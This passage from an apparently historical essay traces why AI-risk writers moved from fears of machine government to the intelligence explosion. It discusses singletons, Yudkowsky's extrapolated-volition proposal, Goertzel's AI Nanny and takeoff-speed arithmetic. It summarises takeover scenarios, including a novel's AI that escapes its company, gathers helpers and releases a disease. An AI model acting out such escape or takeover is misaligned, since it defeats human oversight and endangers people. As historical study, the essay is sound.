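The two ideas spread differently. *The origins of British cybernetics* (Holland and Husbands, 2011) compares the Ratio Club with the Macy conferences, the American meetings where Wiener and his colleagues worked out their ideas. The later Macy conferences influenced people through published transcripts, whereas the Ratio Club influenced other scientists through its members. Someone who first came across Good in the 1990s, quoted in Vinge's essay, would have seen no sign that he had spent years among cyberneticians.

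The club may also have given Good fewer ideas about government to pass on. Its discussions centred on the brain and on what Husbands and Holland call "the mechanisation of mind", while American cybernetics spread into the social sciences. Still, one member, John Westcott, went on to lead a team whose economic models the British Treasury used, and Good himself had proposed putting an oracle under the United Nations. People who read Good decades later dropped that part of his work.

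### What was within reach

Anyone who wanted the older literature could have found it. Hong notes that *God & Golem, Inc.* was widely read and reviewed in the 1960s. *The Human Use of Human Beings* was reissued in 1989, and Hollywood had filmed *Colossus* in 1970. "The Evitable Conflict" is the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot*, so everyone who finished that book, one of the best known in science fiction, had read about machines running the world economy. Kelly, who interviewed Vinge, had just published *Out of Control* (1994), which discusses the history of cybernetics at length.

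Marvin Minsky, who had founded MIT's AI laboratory with McCarthy, wrote an afterword for a 1984 edition of Vinge's novella *True Names*. In it he warned that people who delegate their goals to machines may realise too late that the machines have misinterpreted those goals. The warning is very close to Wiener's. Minsky knew Wiener personally, but told McCarthy that he disagreed with Wiener's ideas and so had not been influenced by him.

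But a book can be widely available without anyone thinking it relevant. McCarthy wrote that "actual influences depend on what is actually read." In about 1979 he asked a panel of AI pioneers which of them had read Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence early in their work, and none said they had. The paper had appeared in a philosophy journal and became well known only after an anthology reprinted it in 1956.

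When authors copy citations from earlier work, a small early difference can become very large. Suppose each new author cites either Good or Wiener, choosing at random in proportion to how often earlier authors cited each. If both start with one citation, every long-run split between them is equally likely, and there is a one in five chance that one of them ends up with more than 90 per cent of the citations. If Good starts with three citations and Wiener with one, Good ends up with the majority seven times out of eight. These results don't depend on whose argument is better, so a lopsided citation record could come from an early accident, such as Vinge happening to quote Good.

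But the pioneers who hadn't read Turing still concluded, as he had, that the way to make a machine intelligent was to program a computer. People can arrive at an idea without reading its first author, and machine government is a simple enough idea that Butler had it while farming sheep in New Zealand. Yudkowsky hadn't read Wiener, which would explain why he didn't cite him, but not why so few people on a lively mailing list, all interested in the future of machines, came to worry about machine government on their own. They may have had a reason to find the idea uninteresting, and several of them had strong views about government.

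### What the Extropians' archive could show

The list's public archive runs from 1996 to 2003. Wei Dai, a reader of Muehlhauser's timeline, made a copy that search engines could index, because the original site blocked them. A historian could use the copy to count how often subscribers mentioned Wiener, Beer or *Colossus*.

Counting how often the names appear would be nearly useless on its own. A search for "Beer" will mostly find posts about the drink. Colossus was also a code-breaking computer at Bletchley Park, where Good worked during the war, and a post that names Wiener may be about his mathematics. Somebody would have to read the posts to see what people were discussing when the names came up, then compare the results with those for an author whom subscribers certainly knew, such as Vinge.

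| If the archive shows that subscribers ... | then the likeliest explanation is that ... |
|---|---|
| hardly ever mentioned Wiener, Beer or *Colossus*, but often mentioned Vinge | the older works had not reached them |
| mentioned them often, but in discussions of mathematics, management or films | they knew the works and didn't connect them with the danger from AI |
| brought them up in discussions of machine takeover and argued against them | they rejected machine government, for reasons the posts might give |
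| mentioned them in 1996 and 1997 but rarely by 2003 | the list narrowed its interests as the intelligence explosion became the main topic |

The first result would favour inheritance, but only for the list as a whole. Yudkowsky read Vinge in about 1995 or 1996, so his formative reading ended at about the time the public archive begins. The private posts of 1991 to 1995 might also show a different mixture of interests. McCarthy complained that a sociologist who wrote about the origins of AI had not interviewed the participants, although almost all of them were still alive. A historian could still try to fill this gap by asking Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson what they had read and whether they kept their old email.

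## The case that political outlook decided

Many Extropians wanted to abolish government, so they may have had little interest in stories about machines taking one over. On this explanation, the people who first argued about AI risk disliked planning, distrusted ministries, and usually asked what a single person or mind would choose to do. An intelligence explosion suits that way of thinking because it requires only a few programmers and a machine, while machine government requires planners, generals, committees and a public that goes along with them.

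### From planners to markets

*Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) traces the politics of transhumanism, the project of radically improving human beings through technology, from the First World War to the present. Transhumanism began on the left. In Britain in the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal wanted to replace capitalism and put scientists in charge of a world government. Bernal approved of central planning, especially the Soviet kind, and expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead the way.

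In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), Bernal suggested that enhanced humans might move into space and keep the Earth as a zoo for everyone else, managed so cleverly that the inhabitants would not notice. Asimov's Machines later managed people in much the same way. But Bernal's managers were enhanced humans, and he wrote before anyone had built a digital computer.

After the Second World War, the biologist Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism". He rejected socialist planning and hoped that education and science would bring nations together. Transhumanism's centre shifted from Britain to the United States, and the movement expanded from biology into computing. By the time transhumanists took a serious interest in computers, most had lost interest in planned economies.

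The Extropians went furthest. Max More, a British philosopher, and his fellow student Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988. More drew on the novelist Ayn Rand and on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who defended markets against planning. He criticised every formal political organisation, including libertarian parties. Some Extropians would have kept a small state to manage money and policing, but Bell and Taillandier found that most wanted to privatise even those, which would leave no institution except the market. Tom Bell imagined a community called Extropia on the open sea, and More looked to space because he expected the Earth to remain "statist".

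Hayek gave them a reason to think that Dubarle's governing machine would not work. He argued in 1945 that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people, and that prices let them use it without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a manufacturer who has never heard of the mine looks for a substitute. A planner would have to know about the mine and every possible substitute, including ones that manufacturers would discover only after the price rose. A faster computer would not solve the planner's problem, because it can't process information that nobody has. In 1988 Drexler and the programmer Mark Miller proposed running computers themselves as markets, in which programs would buy and sell processing time.

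More also had a philosophical reason. He subtitled a 1990 essay "An Eliminativist View of 'The State'". Eliminativism about something is the view that it does not really exist. He called his politics "a politics of individual behaviour". If the state is only individuals behaving in certain ways, there is nothing for a machine to take over.

### FM-2030's government by network

One admired transhumanist, Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, did bring computers and government together. Tiven recounts in *The Future Takes Forever* that Esfandiary, the son of an Iranian diplomat, played basketball for Iran at the 1948 Olympics and worked for a United Nations commission on Palestine before he became a novelist and then a futurist. He later changed his name to FM-2030, after the year he would turn 100.

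In *Optimism One* (1970) and *Up-Wingers* (1973), FM-2030 looked forward to a world without government. He expected "cybernation", in which decentralised computer networks would automate political, economic and scientific work until political institutions had nothing left to do. His programme, which appears in Mahmag's *FM2030- Esfandiari*, called for replacing leaders and representatives with an "electronic democracy" in which everyone would take part directly and immediately in all important decisions. His followers said they did not run for office or seek power.

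Somebody would still have to write the voting software, and its rules could matter more than the votes. Suppose that a population consists of three equal groups, who rank three ways of spending some money:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Schools | Roads | Hospitals |
| **Group 2** | Roads | Hospitals | Schools |
| **Group 3** | Hospitals | Schools | Roads |

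Two groups out of three prefer schools to roads, two prefer roads to hospitals, and two prefer hospitals to schools. If the software holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. For instance, if the first vote is between schools and roads, schools win and then lose to hospitals. A program that chooses the order of the votes therefore decides how to spend the money, even though everyone votes sincerely and the program has no goals of its own. Vinge had the same worry about software for group decisions.

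So cybernation could easily have become a form of machine government, and a critic could have turned it into a warning. Libertarian readers objected to its politics instead. William Danks reviewed both books for Reason in 1974, in *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*. After quoting FM-2030's demand for "instant universal participation that will do away with the very institution of government", he wrote, "This is all wonderful, but there are some problems." One problem was FM-2030's good opinion of the United Nations. Danks also complained of "statist premises" in the second book, and dismissed the idea that cybernation could overcome capitalism as a sign of "outdated socialist economic views".

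Max More praised FM-2030 in *Extropy* in 1995 as a pioneer, and *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* counts him among the significant influences on More. The Extropians shared FM-2030's hopes of living for ever, leaving the Earth and doing without government. They did not share his trust in the United Nations or adopt his plan for a UN-sponsored centre to select which children were born, and they expected markets to do what he had expected networks to do. They knew and admired him, so they can't have dropped cybernation because they had never heard of it. Their choices are the best evidence that political outlook decided which ideas survived.

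This argument has limits, though. FM-2030 presented cybernation as a hope, so anyone who read him looking for dangers would have found no warning to pass on. Cybernetic politics also had successors, but they were mostly optimists too. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) describes a strand of writing about a "Global Brain", with books by Peter Russell in 1983 and Gregory Stock in 1993, in which people and machines linked by telecommunications form a collective intelligence.

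### Bostrom's break with the Extropians

The political explanation fits Bostrom much less well. In 1998 he helped found the World Transhumanist Association, partly to include people who weren't libertarians. He doubted that the market would preserve activities such as leisure and play if they brought no competitive advantage. He wanted the state to subsidise beneficial human enhancements and outlaw harmful ones.

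In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called on states to coordinate against dangerous technologies. He also argued that the need to prevent the destruction of humankind overrides any moral prohibition "against violating national sovereignty". The Extropians disliked sovereignty too, but they wanted to replace it with private contracts, whereas Bostrom would have limited it so that states could do more together.

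If hostility to government had kept machine government out of Bostrom's work, the subject should have appeared once he wanted governments to act, but it is missing from the list of disasters in the same paper. The political explanation could still be partly right if he picked up his questions from the Extropians and kept them after he left. Politics would then be only a distant cause, since he would have kept those questions out of habit.

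In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) treats the break as largely a matter of presentation. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes, a sociologist who later founded a think tank with Bostrom, advised transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and "embrace the need for government action". He thought this would win them public support. Even if Bostrom's motives were tactical, he had included states in his argument and was then free to consider what would happen if machines ran them.

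A love of markets doesn't easily explain Yudkowsky's views either. He wanted a single benevolent machine powerful enough to protect everyone, and Hayek would have objected to it for much the same reasons he objected to a planning ministry. Hughes better explains why the idea appeals to people who distrust politics. If the singularity is inevitable and governments are too slow and stupid to prevent a disaster, only a small group of programmers can affect the outcome. Someone can believe this without caring about markets.

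Hughes led the movement's left wing and called Yudkowsky's project a form of magical thinking, so he was not a neutral observer. But Bell and Taillandier found a similar attitude in both socialists and liberals. Most transhumanists expected to improve the world by changing human nature rather than institutions, gave a leading role to scientific or economic elites, and looked forward to the end of politics as we know it. Haldane had thought selective breeding might one day change people's character as quickly as they could change their institutions. So transhumanists had neglected institutions for decades before any of them read Hayek.

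The movement was also more divided than its reputation suggests. Hughes surveyed members of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, 2005 and 2007 and found that those on the left outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. These figures are weak evidence about the Extropians of 1995, because the association had deliberately recruited people with other views.

Besides, disliking planners is hardly a reason to avoid stories about them. Rand set her novella *Anthem* (1938) in a collectivist state that has banned the word "I". Anyone who shared her fears should have found a state run by a machine both frightening and useful in an argument. To ignore it, a libertarian would also have to believe that machine planning must fail or that states will soon disappear. Many Extropians probably believed both. Dislike of planning therefore explains the Extropians' treatment of FM-2030's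 ideas fairly well, but it explains poorly what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote.

### Thinking in agents

Economists and philosophers often describe a decision-maker as a rational agent that has a goal, compares its options, and picks the one likely to advance that goal most. An author who begins with this model will naturally ask what goals an advanced machine has and how it could achieve them. The older machines often had no goals, or had only those their builders had asked for.

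Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American writing on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence from the 1960s onwards. She distinguished Promethean, spontaneous and scalar ideas of a posthuman future and connected them with liberal ideas about who or what makes history. These include the individual who uses technology to gain unlimited liberty, the market that puts scattered knowledge in order, and the rational adding up of everyone's interests over the long term. No ministry or army makes history in any of them. Bostrom's thinking is much closer to the scalar idea than to the spontaneous one, so he could leave the libertarians and still reason from individuals.

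Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is much harsher. He objects that Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell reduce human and machine intelligence to game-theoretic models of optimising for a goal. He adds that Russell warns that engineers may hand critical tasks to AI systems they can't control, but says nothing about the flawed systems that organisations already use for such tasks. That would be a serious omission, and it is close to the one discussed here. But Grba is not always a careful reader. He says Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge, although *Superintelligence* has a chapter on the possible routes to it.

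In the voting example, the majority's preferences are circular, so the population has no consistent goal and can't count as one rational agent. The program that decides the result has no goal either. Someone using the model can miss a case like this, because looking only at what each agent wants will reveal nobody who is trying to take power.

Yet thinking in terms of agents doesn't rule out machine government. Dubarle used game theory to describe how his machine would govern, and Cade's argument about mechanical ministers can be modeled as a game between two nations. Bostrom could have built a similar model with ministries as the players. But thinking in terms of agents does make a gradual handover of power to machines easier to overlook, especially if nobody involved studies how power changes hands.

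In a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) observed that neither history nor political theory played a prominent part in research on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. The field did draw on law, economics, public policy, mathematics and computer science, among other subjects. Hecker argued that this gap led researchers to think they were almost alone in studying the subject. In 2009 Bostrom counted only three serious books and one major paper on it in recent years. Hecker replied that philosophers such as Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders had discussed closely related questions after the Second World War.

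Hecker suggested the field's practical aims might explain the gap, since historians and political theorists mostly reflect on problems rather than solve them. Training could also explain it, because a socialist mathematician is as likely as a libertarian one to begin with an agent and a goal. For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the claim about agents therefore has better support than the claim about planning, but it is only partly a claim about politics.

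### The interests of funders

Gleiberman calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation, a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her view it serves its founders' beliefs and the financial interests of its backers, many of them technology billionaires with investments in AI, biotechnology and cryptocurrency. Hecker lists Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Peter Thiel and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn among the supporters of research on existential risk. By 2012 Thiel was the main backer of Yudkowsky's institute, according to Hughes, and was also paying for plans to build floating cities outside any state's control.

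Someone who owns a large share of an AI company could have a motive for preferring the story of an intelligence explosion to that of machine government. Wiener and Kaczynski both asked who would control the machines, and an owner may be more comfortable with a danger that comes from the machine itself.

Billionaires can't have influenced the original choice, however, because their support came later. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 and Bostrom published *Existential Risks* in 2002, but Thiel began supporting the institute only in the mid-2000s. The more than $300 million for AI safety that Bell and Taillandier mention has come since 2015. In 2002 the institute was still asking the public, in a line Gleiberman quotes, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?"

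Money could still have helped the choice to last. A donor can support researchers who already share his worries, without telling them what to write, and they will hire and teach others. Gleiberman's evidence for this is mainly that the Extropians' old list of goals closely matches the projects that effective altruists promoted in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, a foundation financed by a cryptocurrency fortune. But donors who sincerely believed in those goals would have produced the same match.

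It is also odd for investors in AI to pay people to warn that AI could kill everyone. Gleiberman's answer is that the warnings work as "inoculation", in which a project's supporters admit its dangers early to protect it from later attacks. This may be true of some donors. But praise for AI and warnings about it then both count as promotion, so it is hard to imagine anything a writer on AI risk could have published that would count against the theory. The foundations' records would be a better test, because they could show whether the foundations rejected proposals to study delegation more often than proposals to study superintelligence, or whether hardly anyone proposed to study delegation.

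## The case that machine government was absorbed, not dropped

AI risk writers may have kept thinking about machine government, contrary to what the explanations so far assume. Bostrom described worlds governed by a single machine, and Yudkowsky proposed what such a machine should do. A defender of both men could argue that they were still writing about machine government, and that it looks unfamiliar only because the machine now comes to power in a different way.

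To test this, it helps to separate the endpoint of a story about machine rule from the route to it and the remedy against it. In *Colossus* the endpoint is a world that obeys a machine, and the route is a president's decision to give a computer control of the missiles. The remedy would have been to leave someone able to disconnect it. A later author could keep that endpoint and change the route and the remedy.

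### The singleton and the sovereign

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Even a moral code might count, if its followers favoured one another so reliably that everyone else found it worth joining. A world government on Earth would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach.

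Bostrom grouped such different things together because all of them can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that separate states may be unable to solve. A singleton could forbid both nations in Cade's dilemma to delegate.

Bostrom wrote that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could enforce a few background conditions that keep people safe, or carry out "some other minimal governmental tasks". He warned against assuming that it would be rigid, unimaginative or meddlesome like a large bureaucracy. Asimov's Machines are about as unobtrusive, though they run a whole economy.

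Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. A sudden lead in AI was only one way it might happen. Support for a singleton could also grow gradually, or after a catastrophe, as support for the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of two world wars. So in 2005 he still saw routes other than an intelligence explosion. But on his slower routes people build a world order themselves, perhaps with the help of AI and surveillance, rather than gradually handing the work of governing to machines.

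"Sovereign", from *Superintelligence*, sounds even more political. It means an AI that acts in the world on its own judgement to pursue broad, long-range aims. Bostrom contrasted it with an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out one command and waits for the next. Quillette (2024) describes sovereigns as "digital government".

That gloss makes "sovereign" more political than Bostrom did. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI doing an office job on its own initiative would also be a sovereign, and one reader there suggested self-driving cars as a present-day example. "Sovereign" describes how independently a machine acts, while "singleton" describes how much power an agency has, so a machine that was both would govern the world. Dubarle's machine, which works out decisions for a government to carry out, is closer to an oracle.

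### Yudkowsky's extrapolated wishes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tries to say what a superintelligence should do with its power. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. Fred's "volition" is what he would ask for if he knew the facts.

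The machine would estimate what everyone alive would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing something about, and a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky was already revising these rules before he finished the essay. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, a machine early in its development should call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

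Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point. People's extrapolated wishes might be to replace the machine with a different superintelligence, a "legislative procedure" or a constitution. If they were to keep it, he hoped it would set a few background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, and leave the details of people's lives alone. This closely resembles the discreet singleton Bostrom described the following year.

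The proposal also deals with Wiener's question about who would control the machine. Yudkowsky thought the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. To find a fair rule, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled enough to build the machine and sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them not to trust their present opinions and to include everyone in the extrapolation, and he thought they would give him the same advice. If each side would want its enemies to follow the rule, neither has much reason to fight over who builds the machine.

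This is a serious answer to Wiener, but it works only for builders who are already cautious and fair. Yudkowsky left out people who just want to take over the world, the kind Wiener worried about most. He also admitted that the programmers' choice of method could greatly affect what the machine eventually did.

The essay shows that by 2004 Yudkowsky knew Williamson's "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people at the cost of their freedom. He thought careless builders were very unlikely to produce a world like that, because they would have to solve nearly all the technical problems of making a friendly machine and overlook only liberty. He thought their machine was much more likely to kill everyone, perhaps by covering the solar system with tiny smiling faces after being trained to make people smile.

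Yudkowsky's discussion of Williamson's story is some of the best evidence for absorption. He treated its ending as a rare near miss in the design of a superintelligence, but ignored how the story reaches that ending. People welcome Williamson's robots into their homes, and nothing in Yudkowsky's reasoning makes that unlikely.

Yudkowsky has also become more careful about the proposal. His later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, presents it as something to do with a very advanced AI only if its makers are "extremely confident" that they can give it complicated goals.

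### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, came closer to the older idea of machine government in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), which proposed a machine about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and command a huge number of robots. Its job would be to prevent dangerous technologies and help end disease and scarcity while people worked out what kind of singularity they wanted.

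People would therefore install a governing machine to hold back the intelligence explosion. Goertzel compared this AI Nanny to government, which he disliked but thought necessary because the alternative was armed gangs. When critics said the plan would need a world government, he answered that it would, "sort of". Either one group would impose the Nanny without asking everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more than they do now. His journal article the next year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, presented the Nanny as a way Chalmers's explosion might not happen, because people had chosen to delay it or prevent it permanently.

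Goertzel gave the Nanny several safeguards. It would strongly avoid any action that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. Within 200 years, it would have to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI. He conceded that it might misread the instruction to listen, and called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

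According to a reference page called *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon objected that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of a friendly AI. They are probably right, since even a mildly superhuman machine with that much power is dangerous if it misreads its goals. But the objection turns a proposal about government into a question about programming, and does not address who would run the surveillance before the Nanny was ready or which government would choose its goals.

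### Wiener returns as a theorist of goals

Wiener wanted people to stay in the feedback loop so that they could stop the machine in time. AI risk writers mostly recommended getting the machine's goals right before it acts. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) cites Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell for the importance of aligning a machine's goals with ours "*before* the machine takes control". In this summary, people have to prepare for the takeover.

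Later writers cited Wiener himself in support of the new remedy. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to make AI systems act on human values, traces the subject to his 1960 article. It quotes his sentence about purposes in full, then turns to a 2014 interview in which Russell called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of AI risks to whole societies, also credits Wiener with seeing how hard it is to match "the purpose put into the machine" to what people actually prefer.

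Bostrom had used the same sentence in a 2014 endnote. When these three works introduce Wiener, none mentions his fear that a few people would use governing machines to control everyone else. Three works are a small sample of a large field, and the latest is from 2023, so they can't show whether writers still use him this way.

Critch and Russell quote six words of Wiener's sentence, all from the second half, which says that people had better be sure of the machine's purpose. The first half limits this advice to a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", because it acts too fast for people to learn what it is doing. An engineer could remove that condition by slowing the machine down or giving its operators better information. If the machine is a superintelligence, the condition probably always applies, and only the advice about purposes is left.

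The rest of the paper makes it more surprising that Critch and Russell cite Wiener for the problem of goals. They complain that most research on AI risks has concentrated on a single misaligned system. In one of their stories, competition pushes companies to automate their management until people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. They compare this with ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. Butler's professor made a similar argument about human dependence on machines. So by 2023 the old idea that machines could come to rule through human dependence had returned to AI risk writing, at least in this paper.

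There were good reasons to rely less on human operators. *Superintelligence 15* notes that a person who has to approve every decision slows the machine down. The machine's owner may then lose to competitors whose machines are more independent. Previewing the machine's plans may not help much either, because a machine that is confidently wrong about what people value won't be able to identify which part of the plan to point out to them.

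Human operators can be dangerous as well. Commenting on the same guide, the science writer Clay Farris Naff said that someone like Stalin might be in charge of an oracle or a genie. He thought the machine should therefore have some independence, such as the ability to refuse an order for genocide. Wiener had feared the same sort of owner, but Naff used that fear to argue for taking the decision away from people.

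### After a mistake

The defender is right that writers never stopped discussing machine government. But much of the older writing was about what people could still do once the machine was running, and the newer proposals differ greatly from Dubarle's on this point.

| | Dubarle's governing machine | Yudkowsky's extrapolation | Goertzel's AI Nanny |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supplies the aims?** | The government that uses it | Everyone alive, through the machine's estimate of what they would want; programmers choose the method | Whoever programs its list of goals |
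| **Who can change them?** | The same government | Before launch, programmers may stop the machine but not steer it; afterwards, only people's extrapolated wishes count | Nobody directly, though people may persuade the Nanny that it has misread them |
| **What happens after an error?** | New figures show the result, and officials can try something else while they still know how | Before launch, a shutdown; afterwards, the machine has to recognise the error | The Nanny accepts correction, or people wait up to 200 years |

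Dubarle's machine is much worse on the first question, because it serves whoever controls the state. Yudkowsky's is worse on the last, which he accepted because he thought anyone who could steer a running machine would in effect rule the world. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote of the programmers. Eventually they would have to give up even the off switch and set the machine "irrevocably in motion".

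Before then, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. Yudkowsky was unsure even about that, because people might veto a future better than their own present. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, some of them because slavery had ended.

After the launch, the machine would correct itself by prediction. If it foresaw that people would come to regret a rule, it would change the rule before they did. Someone could heat a house in a similar way, by calculating how much warmth it loses and setting the boiler to match. The house never gets cold if the calculation is right, but it may be too hot all winter if the calculation is wrong. A thermostat would soon correct the temperature, whatever the cause of the error.

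The extrapolating machine does get some feedback, because people's actual decisions count for something in its estimate of their wishes. But the machine decides how much each protest should count, using the same model that provoked the protest. If Fred wants the diamond and shouts for box A when the diamond is in box B, the machine is right to overrule him. If the machine is mistaken about where the diamond is, it will overrule him just as confidently, and observers could not tell the two cases apart until someone opened the box.

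Yudkowsky saw this danger among people, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought a machine could be an exception because it might extrapolate volition far more reliably than a person, and he wanted proof of this before anyone launched it. The proposal depends on that test, since people could not repeat it after launch.

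The other loss under a singleton is rival institutions. Bostrom himself explained that when one state adopts a ruinous system, its people can leave, other states may overtake it or intervene, and reformers can copy successful neighbours. People under a bad singleton would have none of these remedies.

A singleton might still be worth having if it were much less likely to go wrong. Suppose each of many states has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad in any year, and a bad state has a 5 per cent chance of recovering each year, thanks to its neighbours. In the long run, about one state in six is bad. A singleton ten times as reliable has a 0.1 per cent chance of turning bad each year but, with no neighbours, never recovers. The chance that it has turned bad passes one in six after 183 years and reaches 63 per cent after a thousand. On these invented figures, Goertzel's limit of 200 years is about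 right. But his Nanny would hand over power to another machine, and a Nanny that had misread its goals might not hand over power at all.

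## Does machine rule need a sudden jump in capability?

AI risk writers were right to set aside the older stories of machine government if a sudden capability gain is near, meaning that machines will go from roughly human to far greater ability too quickly for institutions to respond. A ministry's ten-year handover of its planning to a machine hardly matters if a laboratory builds a superintelligence in the third year. But if ability rises over decades, the writers passed over the danger that comes first, which is that governments hand their decisions to machines.

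### How long each redesign takes

Good's argument doesn't specify how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes a fixed multiple of the previous one's time.

| Each redesign takes ... | Time for 5 | Time for 10 | Time for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **half as long as the last** | 23 months | just under 24 months | just under 24 months |
| **nine-tenths as long** | 4 years | 6.5 years | 9 years |
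| **equally long** | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| **1.2 times as long** | 7 years | 26 years | 187 years |

If each redesign takes half as long as the last, the redesigns take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. The total never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many redesigns fit into two years. If each takes nine-tenths as long as the last, infinitely many fit into ten years, which is enough time for two or three general elections. If each takes equally long, progress is steady. If each takes 1.2 times as long as the last, progress slows down, as Thorstad would expect when ideas get harder to find. Good's premise that every machine can design a better one is true in all four cases.

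The result also changes if each redesign must take some minimum time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). With a three-month minimum, redesign times stop halving after 18 months, and progress continues at four times its original pace without speeding up further. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

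Nine economists made a similar distinction in September 2026 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Their measure is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. They ask how much faster new improvements arrive when efficiency is 1 per cent higher and the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If improvements arrive more than 1 per cent faster, progress speeds up without outside help, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If they arrive exactly 1 per cent faster, growth is steady, and below that it gradually slows towards zero. If each redesign doubles efficiency, the four rows of the table correspond to 2, 1.15, 1 and 0.74 per cent.

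Cunningham and his co-authors quote Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and disagree. Besides facing diminishing returns, researchers may run short of something that AI can't supply. They also point out that the percentage can change, so an acceleration may sustain itself for a while and then stop.

So machines can improve quickly for years without any self-sustaining acceleration, and a self-sustaining acceleration can be too slow to take anyone by surprise.

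### One project against the world

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in November and December 2008 on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected a machine's ability to rise within a single project, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He reasoned that people had improved their tools and sciences for thousands of years while their brains stayed much the same, but a machine that rewrote its own program would improve the ability it used to make improvements.

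Yudkowsky thought such a loop would almost always either die out or run away. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. The table agrees, with steady growth at a single value, an explosion on one side and a slowdown on the other. But an explosion can be slow. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes 98 per cent as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into fifty years, and the first decade would be hard to tell from steady progress.

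Hanson also thought growth could become very fast. He had argued that year that the world economy took roughly 900 years to double in the farming era and about 15 in the industrial one, and that another such change could cut the doubling time to a month or less. But he doubted that one project could leave everyone else behind. He imagined a company asking investors for money to build tools so good at improving one another that the company would soon outgrow the rest of the economy. Douglas Engelbart had tried something like this in the 1960s, when his laboratory invented the computer mouse and used its own tools to build better tools. Other people copied the inventions, and the laboratory never dominated the industry. Hanson expected AI to come from many small improvements that developers would buy or copy from one another.

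Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs could not easily exchange parts of their minds, and that a project far in the lead would have little reason to trade. Later events have favoured Yudkowsky on some points and Hanson on others. Hanson had defended a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and general learning methods have done far better. But those methods needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson estimated that models anyone can download were four months behind the best proprietary ones. Their estimate can't include models that companies haven't released, so a leader could be further ahead than it looks.

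Yudkowsky's present case depends less on how fast machines improve. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that builders can test a machine only while it is too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods then have to work on one that could. The argument applies whether the machine took a week or twenty years to become that strong.

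The speed at which capability grows still affects how bad this problem is. If growth is slow, the last machine that builders can safely test is only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one, so what they learn from it is more likely to apply to the dangerous one. The book's argument depends on the difference being important, though not necessarily large.

The book's illustrative story even resembles the older ones. An AI called Sable escapes from its company, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that leaves people needing AI to find cures. It becomes superintelligent only towards the end, when people already depend on AI to survive.

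### How fast AI is improving

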